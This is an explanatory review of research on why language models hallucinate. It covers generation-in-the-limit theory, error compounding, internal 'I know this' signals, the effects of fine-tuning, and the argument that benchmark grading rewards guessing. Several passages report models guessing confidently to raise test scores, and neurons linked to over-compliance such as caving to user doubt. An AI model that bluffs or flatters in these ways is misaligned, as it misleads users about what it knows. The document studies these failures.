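Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm keeps a series of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from the narrowest it has reached. The true language eventually joins this series permanently. Every later candidate in the series is contained in the true language, so the output is valid from then on. Trying the candidates in order would not work, because if the algorithm chose all whole numbers when the true language was the even numbers, no valid example would ever contradict that choice.

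Early on, the algorithm may choose too broad a language and produce invalid strings, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. Later, it may draw on a smaller and smaller part of the true language. In the number example, an algorithm that always added 6 would produce 16, 22 and 28 but never 12 or 14.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem offers limited reassurance about chatbots. For infinite lists of candidate languages, it sets no limit on how many examples the algorithm needs, and the algorithm generally cannot determine when it has seen enough. The basic version also lets the algorithm produce any valid statement, whereas a user who asks for Mia's birthday wants that particular fact. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to prompts, provided that every candidate language contains infinitely many valid continuations of each prompt.

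### The trade-off between validity and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that the loss of coverage is often unavoidable. They say a generator has breadth if it can produce every valid string that was not in its training data.

Suppose the algorithm has worked out that the numbers are two apart, and the smallest it has seen is −10. The language might start at −10, in which case −12 is invalid, or it might contain all the even numbers, in which case a generator that can never produce −12 lacks breadth. More examples do not resolve this kind of uncertainty, because there is always a smallest number so far, and lower ones might just be rare. An algorithm that never goes below the smallest number it has seen makes no errors here, but it may leave out infinitely many valid numbers.

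The general theorem applies to every list of candidates for which Gold's identification problem is impossible, including most of the interesting ones. For such a list, no generator can eventually achieve both validity and breadth if a program can determine which strings the generator can produce. Kalavasis and colleagues show that all models that write one token at a time meet this condition, including those that use other software such as a code interpreter. The impossibility remains even if the generator may miss a finite number of valid strings, at least if the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing.

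A generator fails this standard of validity if it has any chance of producing an invalid string, even one in a trillion. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that covers everything and almost never errs.

It also assumes that the algorithm receives only valid examples. If the algorithm is told that −12 is invalid, it can determine that the language starts at −10. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both valid and invalid examples, an algorithm can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of candidates. They suggest that post-training could help because it can include feedback on wrong answers. But real feedback covers only a small sample of possible errors, and the theorem guarantees success only in the limit.

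Later work has extended this framework. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) examines how quickly an algorithm can reach valid output and whether it must give up breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) studies how valid output and breadth relate to stability, meaning that the generator eventually stops changing. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies programs that detect hallucinations. In the number example, a detector that had seen only valid numbers could not tell whether −12 was an error either. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) studies algorithms with limited memory, which is more realistic because a language model cannot store all its training text word for word.

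### Whether errors compound

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that the fault lies in the architecture. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they choose each token on the basis of those before it. LeCun pictures the correct answers as a branching tree, and supposes that each new token has a probability *e* of leaving it. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

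*P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ*

If *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. The table shows how quickly the probability falls for longer answers.

| Error probability per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

LeCun wrote in a thread, reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training can reduce *e* but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that are not autoregressive. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he concluded in his slides that language models "cannot be made factual".

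The formula depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers and gets 1% of its tokens wrong, but all the errors fall in one answer out of every hundred, in which every token is wrong. Then 99% of its answers are entirely correct, not the 36.6% that the formula gives. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

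The risk also varies from token to token. In "Mia was born on 1 April", nearly all the risk is in the date. The chance that the whole answer is correct is (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), where each *e* is the risk of an error at that token if all earlier tokens are correct. As the answer grows, this product approaches zero only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. A long explanation that follows safely from an established fact may add very little risk.

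Results on short questions suggest that compounding is not the main cause of factual errors. GPT-4o was correct on only about 39% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. If a typical answer took five tokens, the formula would imply an error probability of about 17% per token. At that rate, the model would almost never write a correct paragraph. It is far more likely that GPT-4o writes most tokens reliably but lacks particular facts.

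The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems, especially those in which a verifier checks the output. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token but, once wrong, a 20% chance per token of correcting the mistake. In the long run it would be correct about 95% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.21), and this share would not keep falling as the output grew longer. The 20% is only an illustration, and the calculation is relevant only if the user cares about the final answer and not about every step.

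Writing more can make a model more accurate. In an example from the OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. If every extra token carried the same risk of an irreversible error, the longer response should have been less reliable.

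Errors sometimes build on one another, as they did in HalluHard's conversations about law, research and medicine. But the effect varies between tasks and did not appear in coding.

Replacing autoregressive models would not remove the problem of missing facts either. According to the preprint, human speakers also produce one word at a time, and its lower bound does not depend on the order in which a model generates words.

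### Whether models need a model of the world

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, attributes hallucination to the lack of a stable "world model", an internal representation of people, things and events that a system can consult and update. He argues that language models learn which words tend to go together, so they can combine true fragments about different people into a false biography.

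The Decoder reports a related criticism from LeCun, who says language models have superhuman knowledge in text form but no fundamental understanding of physical reality. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind disagreed, pointing out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. He also cited evidence that they develop internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

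Marcus may be right that better world models would prevent some errors, such as biographies that contradict themselves. But his claim is a hypothesis about current systems and does not prove that hallucination is inevitable. The program with a database and a calculator does not hallucinate, even though it has no model of the world. A person who understands the world very well still cannot work out a stranger's birthday, but can admit to not knowing it.

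### What the proofs leave open

Together, the proofs rule out a model that answers every possible question and never makes an error. OpenAI agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. But a user does not need a model to answer everything, and may accept a very small risk of error.

The proofs also do not imply any particular hallucination rate. They apply equally to GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, so they cannot explain why GLM-5's rate was so much lower, and they do not rule out further reductions. However, to abstain on the right questions, a model must be able to detect that it lacks the answer, and experiments are needed to determine whether current models can.

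## What models can tell about their own ignorance

A model that invents an answer may have no internal signal that it lacks the fact, or it may have one and answer anyway. If the signal exists, post-training only has to teach the model to act on it; otherwise, the model needs more knowledge or an outside check. Experiments since 2022 have found a usable signal for many errors, but not all.

### Asking models whether they know

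In an early test, Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. Anthropic also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This worked well and partly carried over to new kinds of task, although the predicted probabilities were less reliable there. The predicted probabilities also rose, as they should, when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint.

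OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. Its internal state might still indicate when a fact is missing, even if the probabilities of its answers no longer show this clearly.

Researchers therefore began to look at hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from these numbers. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) tested a model on each question several times and labelled the question "unknown" if every answer was wrong. Probes predicted this label accurately. Their accuracy rose quickly through the early and middle layers, so the model seems to need some computation before the information is available.

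A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a hidden state down into many "features", few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and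 the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

Changing these features affected whether the model answered questions. The chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model normally declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them and also declined a question about a famous player. When they stopped the model from using that feature, it declined far less often. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and a Llama model.

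Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained-only version of Gemma, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently put an existing signal to use. But the model's statements about itself did not reliably reflect that signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in more detail in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of papers on how models work internally. They traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Any question in the chat format activates "can't answer" features, which make the model more likely to apologise. A name activates "unknown name" features, which have the same effect. If the model recognises the name, "known answer"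 features suppress both groups, and the model answers.

For example, the model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. The researchers then changed the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Boosted "known answer" features | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
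| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppressed "known answer" features | It sometimes gave a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Boosted "unknown name" features | It did not refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a little-known researcher | Boosted "known answer" features | It invented an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Strongly suppressed "known answer" features | It eventually declined instead of inventing an answer |

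The Karpathy question shows how a partly familiar name can lead to a hallucination. Without any intervention, the model credited him with a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Recognising Karpathy's name apparently suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. The same mechanism could explain why models in the HalluHard tests hallucinated more about obscure real artworks and papers than about invented ones.

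The account is based on a few prompts, and one of the interventions in the table failed. The researchers also had to change the features far beyond their normal range, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The account is still fairly convincing in outline, because Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in models from two other companies.

A model can also recognise a name without having correct information about it. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, describes tests of the same mechanism in other languages. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the researcher could still steer the model in the usual way. The features seem to indicate that the model has an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

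### How well internal signals detect errors

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model does not decline to answer. The best one in a small Gemma chat model was also active on news text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, which means that it gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, so the feature is useful but still ranks many pairs the wrong way round.

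Other probes score higher, and some work across languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports strong detection on tests translated into French, Bangla and Amharic without separate training for each language. The translated questions cover the same facts, so this does not show that the detector works on new subjects.

Hidden states may also add little to the information in a model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from that information and then added the model's hidden states. AUROC rose by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions and by only 0.004 on open-ended ones. Many earlier studies had tested hidden states alone or compared them with simple alternatives, which made hidden states look more valuable than they were.

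A successful probe also does not prove that a model has knowledge of itself. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) use the hidden states of a model reading another model's answer, and they achieved an average AUROC of 0.859 on grounded tasks. The reading model's hidden states were evidently enough to detect many unsupported claims from the text alone. This is less surprising than it would be for closed-book questions, because the reading model can compare the answer with the source document. *Grounding Probes* did not test the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so it does not show whether those would have worked better.

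### The search for hallucination neurons

Some researchers have looked for the signal in individual neurons, the smallest computing units of a network. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open-weight models each trivia question ten times. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the answer itself, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups using as few neurons as possible, which turned out to be fewer than one in a thousand.

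On new trivia questions, these classifiers were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions, and usually on questions about things that do not exist. Accuracy on the questions about invented things was 95.9% for Google's Gemma 3 27B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, worse than the 50.6% for a classifier built on random neurons.

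Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. As activity rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth. If so, some hallucinations happen because the model's tendency to answer is too strong, not because it has no sign that it lacks the fact.

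The same classifiers also worked on the models before post-training, and post-training had changed these neurons relatively little, so the tendency seems to begin in pretraining. But Gao and colleagues found that simply reducing these neurons' activity did not effectively control hallucination.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection succeeded again, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions typed into a search engine. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected for Gemma behaved much like other neurons the classifier had ignored, and none was selected for all three question sets. The signal is probably spread over many neurons, and the classifier picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

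When Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. Because their grading counted refusals as incorrect, the experiment cannot show whether the model made more errors, which is the opposite of what a cure for hallucination should do, or declined to answer more often. The same grading rule means that their detector may partly have learned to recognise refusals.

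It is also uncertain how far the neurons generalise. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained a detector on each of six subjects and tested it on all six. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a detector was trained on and 0.563 on the others, barely better than guessing. Cavus and colleagues had more success. Their detector trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions and 0.72 on the search questions, though the one trained on biomedical questions scored only 0.63 on trivia.

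The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. The six subjects included the sentiment of financial news, moral judgements and vulnerabilities in computer code. A model that misjudges the tone of a headline has made a mistake but hasn't invented a fact. The poor transfer is therefore good evidence against a universal error detector, but weaker evidence against a signal that works across different kinds of factual question.

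### Teaching a model to answer beyond its knowledge

Post-training can weaken the link between having knowledge and giving an answer. One way is fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example questions and answers. If the person who wrote an example knew a fact that the model has not learned, the example trains the model to state something it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a version of Google's PaLM 2. To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked each question with ten different sets of examples, collecting 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

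The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it became worse at answering questions about other facts. A simple formula fitted the results well:

*accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and *U* is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%, while one that has learned everything would score 36.4%. Since every training example contained an answer rather than an abstention, lower accuracy in practice meant more false answers.

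The damage extended to facts that the model had known well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version only on unknown facts. After a short training run, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right. By the time it had learned its whole training set, the figure had fallen to 55.8%. A version trained for as long on facts the model already knew well scored 98.4%.

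Developers can avoid most of this harm. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5–10 passes through the data instead of 50, the unknown facts did almost no damage because the model had learned few of them. Removing the unknown facts from the training set also worked. The best results came from training on facts that the original model got right some of the time, rather than only on the facts it knew best.

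*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for such errors. When a model is finetuned on questions about unfamiliar things, it cannot easily learn the right answers, but it can learn what the answers usually look like. It then gives a similar answer whenever it meets an unfamiliar question. If the answers in the finetuning examples always contain a confident name or date, the model learns to give one too.

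The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to splitting its answers evenly between B and C.

Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model answered most familiar questions correctly and abstained more often as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. To teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, the "I don't know" examples therefore have to match the gaps in that particular model's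 knowledge. Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast with reinforcement learning when they changed the reward for abstaining.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a model that has just learned a new fact becomes more likely to give the same answer in unrelated contexts. It also notes that earlier studies mostly used closed-book questions and mixed different types of knowledge in training.

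These experiments show that fine-tuning can cause hallucinations, but not how many of a commercial chatbot's errors come from it. Outsiders rarely see the fine-tuning data, and developers already use some of the remedies. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, for instance, says that examples encouraging refusals improved the model's factuality. The neurons that Gao and colleagues found originate in pretraining, which also suggests that fine-tuning is not the only cause.

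### Confident errors that leave little signal

A model can be confidently wrong even about a fact it has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly every time. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. For each of three measures of certainty, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

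These errors were partly systematic. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of high-probability errors that followed two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors. Post-training made the problem worse, in line with OpenAI's finding about GPT-4. About 20% of the pretrained Mistral 7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

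One of the introductions told the model that guessing was better than not answering, so Simhi and colleagues probably provoked more errors than ordinary users would. Their results still show that a model can make a confident error without lacking the relevant fact. *HACK* (2025) accordingly classifies hallucinations both by whether the model knows the relevant fact and by how certain it is.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, investigated why some errors are so hard to detect. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, which they call an "unassociated" error. If a model states that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, they call the error "associated", because the model is drawing on his real connection to the city, where he lived and worked.

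To tell them apart, they blocked the model from using information about the person or thing named in the prompt. They classed an error as associated if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. On 12,293 prompts, Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The best probe detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.69. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than guessing. Hidden states mostly showed whether the model was recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer was true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues defined the groups, but interventions that played no part in the definition gave the same pattern.

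Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. They made up roughly 1% of answers on the least popular subjects and 14% on the most popular.

Cheang and colleagues also trained the Llama model to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of them.

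Applying the first set of refusal rates to all 12,293 prompts gives a rough idea of the overall effect, assuming that the model's other answers stay the same:

| Share of all prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28.5% | 20.1% |
| Unassociated errors | 60.0% | 10.8% |
| Associated errors | 11.4% | 8.2% |
| Abstentions | 0% | 60.9% |

The error rate would fall from about 71% to 19%, so most of this model's hallucinations came with a signal it could learn to act on. The model would also lose nearly a third of its correct answers. Associated errors would grow from 16% of all errors to 43%, so more of the remaining falsehoods would be about well-known subjects and hard to distinguish from real knowledge.

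## The argument that grading rewards guessing

Many hallucinations come with an internal signal that the model lacks the answer, and post-training can teach a model to act on that signal. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess so often because grading rewards it. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, and a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. They first made this argument in a September 2025 preprint. They added an experiment to the *Nature* version, which appeared online in April 2026 and in print in May.

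"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares language models to students taking an exam. A student gets no marks for leaving a question blank, so she may as well bluff. Outside school she learns not to, because making up a friend's birthday, for example, soon leads to embarrassment. Language models are mostly evaluated with exams, so on this account they always behave as if they were taking one.

### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

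Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof assumes that each question has at least one answer that would earn the point, and that the number of possible answers is finite. It then takes three steps:

1. An abstention always scores 0.
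2. At least one answer is correct, so the probabilities that the test-taker gives to the possible answers must add up to at least 1. They cannot all be zero.
3. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. For at least one answer, *p* is above zero, so giving that answer beats abstaining.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses on all of them, it can expect 30 points and 70 false answers, whereas abstaining would give it no points and no false answers. Even a model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right with any date, so guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

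The same logic discourages vague but true answers. OpenAI's preprint mentions that Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A grader that expects an exact date would give no credit for "sometime in autumn", while "30 September" could be right.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention whenever the search fails. The proof does not cover questions whose official answer is that nobody can tell. For example, one test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The correct answer, "unknown", earns the point.

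### How large a penalty has to be

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. The expected score of a guess with probability *p* of being right is:

*p − L(1 − p)*

Guessing beats abstaining when this is above zero. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a guess is worthwhile only if:

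*p > L/(1 + L)*

The preprint illustrates the effect on rankings with two imaginary models. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B is the same except that it always guesses instead of abstaining. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and Model B has a 30% chance of being right on each of the other 40. Model B would then get 72 right and 28 wrong.

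| Penalty for a wrong answer (*L*) | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of a 30% guess | Model A's total | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.30 | 60 | 72 |
| ¼ | 20% | +0.125 | 60 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 60 | 44 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 60 | −12 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | 60 | −180 |

A small penalty may not change the ranking. Model B still beats Model A when *L* = ¼, which was the rule on the SAT, the American college admissions test, before 2016. With five options per question, that penalty made a purely random guess worth nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option still gained by guessing.

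Partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentives without negative marks. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 0.75, guessing is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right, just as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they considered it easier to understand.

### Ten influential benchmarks

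To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks and share three of them. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single benchmark.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
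|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, such as using no commas | A program checks each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real user chats | A model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |
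| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | The patch must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert questions | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer | None |

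WildBench is only a slight exception. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to replies that do not help the user in a meaningful way, which probably includes "I don't know". A "fair" reply gets 5 or 6 points even if it contains factual errors or hallucinations, so a model could still score higher by making something up.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its main ranking uses accuracy alone.

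The sample is small, and two of the four researchers chose it, so the ratio of nine to one is not a reliable estimate for all benchmarks. HELM alone includes hundreds of evaluations, a fraction of which accept "I don't know". But developers clearly care about these ten tests. Google reported results on several of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has published results on at least five.

Their relevance to factual hallucination varies. A failed software patch is not a false statement about the world, and a model that always attempts a patch may still decline to guess a person's birthday. The argument holds only if models carry the habit of attempting everything over from coding and mathematics to factual questions, or if developers score both kinds of task the same way. Kalai and colleagues do not test either condition.

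### How scores could shape a model

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use benchmark scores throughout development to choose training data, model designs and training methods. For example, a team might train two versions of a model with different post-training data. If one version abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will have higher accuracy on nearly every test in the table. The team may keep it for that reason, without intending to build a model that guesses. After many such choices, the final model would guess more than if the team had used a different score.

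This process does not require training on the test questions. The model also needs no information about how it will be graded, because developers do the selecting. Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. If the training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, a correct guess makes future guessing more likely, while an abstention receives no reward.

The *Nature* article gives little evidence of how often either happens inside companies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), which is mainly about test questions leaking into training data, makes a similar claim about competition on leaderboards. It too suggests only that developers may have a hidden incentive to optimise for exam success.

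### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how the answer will be scored. They call such a question "open rubric", and the usual kind, which leaves the scoring unstated, "closed rubric". The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. If the question doesn't state the penalty, any level of caution in the model's answers will be wrong for some scoring rule. If it does, one model can in principle do best under every rule.

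Their experiment asks whether a developer who looked at the scores would want to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the full SimpleQA test in February 2026. The method, which they call a mitigation, is a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first one. If they disagree, it returns "I don't know".

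They tested each model with and without this check, first with no mention of scoring. They then added a rubric to each question. For a penalty of 3, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit. For a penalty of zero, they told it to make its best guess. The table gives the scores per 100 questions without and with the check.

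| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | Net score, scoring unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the scoring was unstated, the mitigation lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, but it reduced errors by much more. Wrong answers (accuracy minus net score) fell from 44 to 14 per 100 for GPT-5 and from 47 to 15 for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected the method for all four models.

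When the rubric was stated, the mitigation raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, so a developer who used these scores would have adopted it. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation and would have done better by abstaining on every question. They usually abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

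At zero penalty, the instructions were never to abstain, so a method that abstains could not help. Kalai and colleagues replaced it with one that picks the better of the two answers. This second method produced the gains of 1 or 2 points in the "told to guess" column, and it might well have raised accuracy with the scoring unstated too. The experiment therefore shows that a system can use a stated rule to choose between procedures, and that it then no longer has to sacrifice accuracy in order to abstain when errors are penalized. It does not show that one fixed procedure works best under every rule.

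Stating the scoring rule also makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge. When the rule was not stated, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 12 points lower than Grok 4's, but Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions. When both models were told to guess, the gap shrank to 3 points.

Of OpenAI's two small models, o4-mini had the higher accuracy when the scoring was unstated, but GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2% when the prompt told both to guess. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. By guessing, GPT-5-mini gave 5.8 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong answers, or nearly ten for each correct one gained, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

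### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An open rubric is useful only if models can adjust to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of post-training. With the rubric from the *Nature* experiment and a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

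With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold. The models were evidently responding to the mention of abstention rather than to the stakes.

One possible reason is that the models could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46, but on ordinary questions they still abstained only about 3 points more often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

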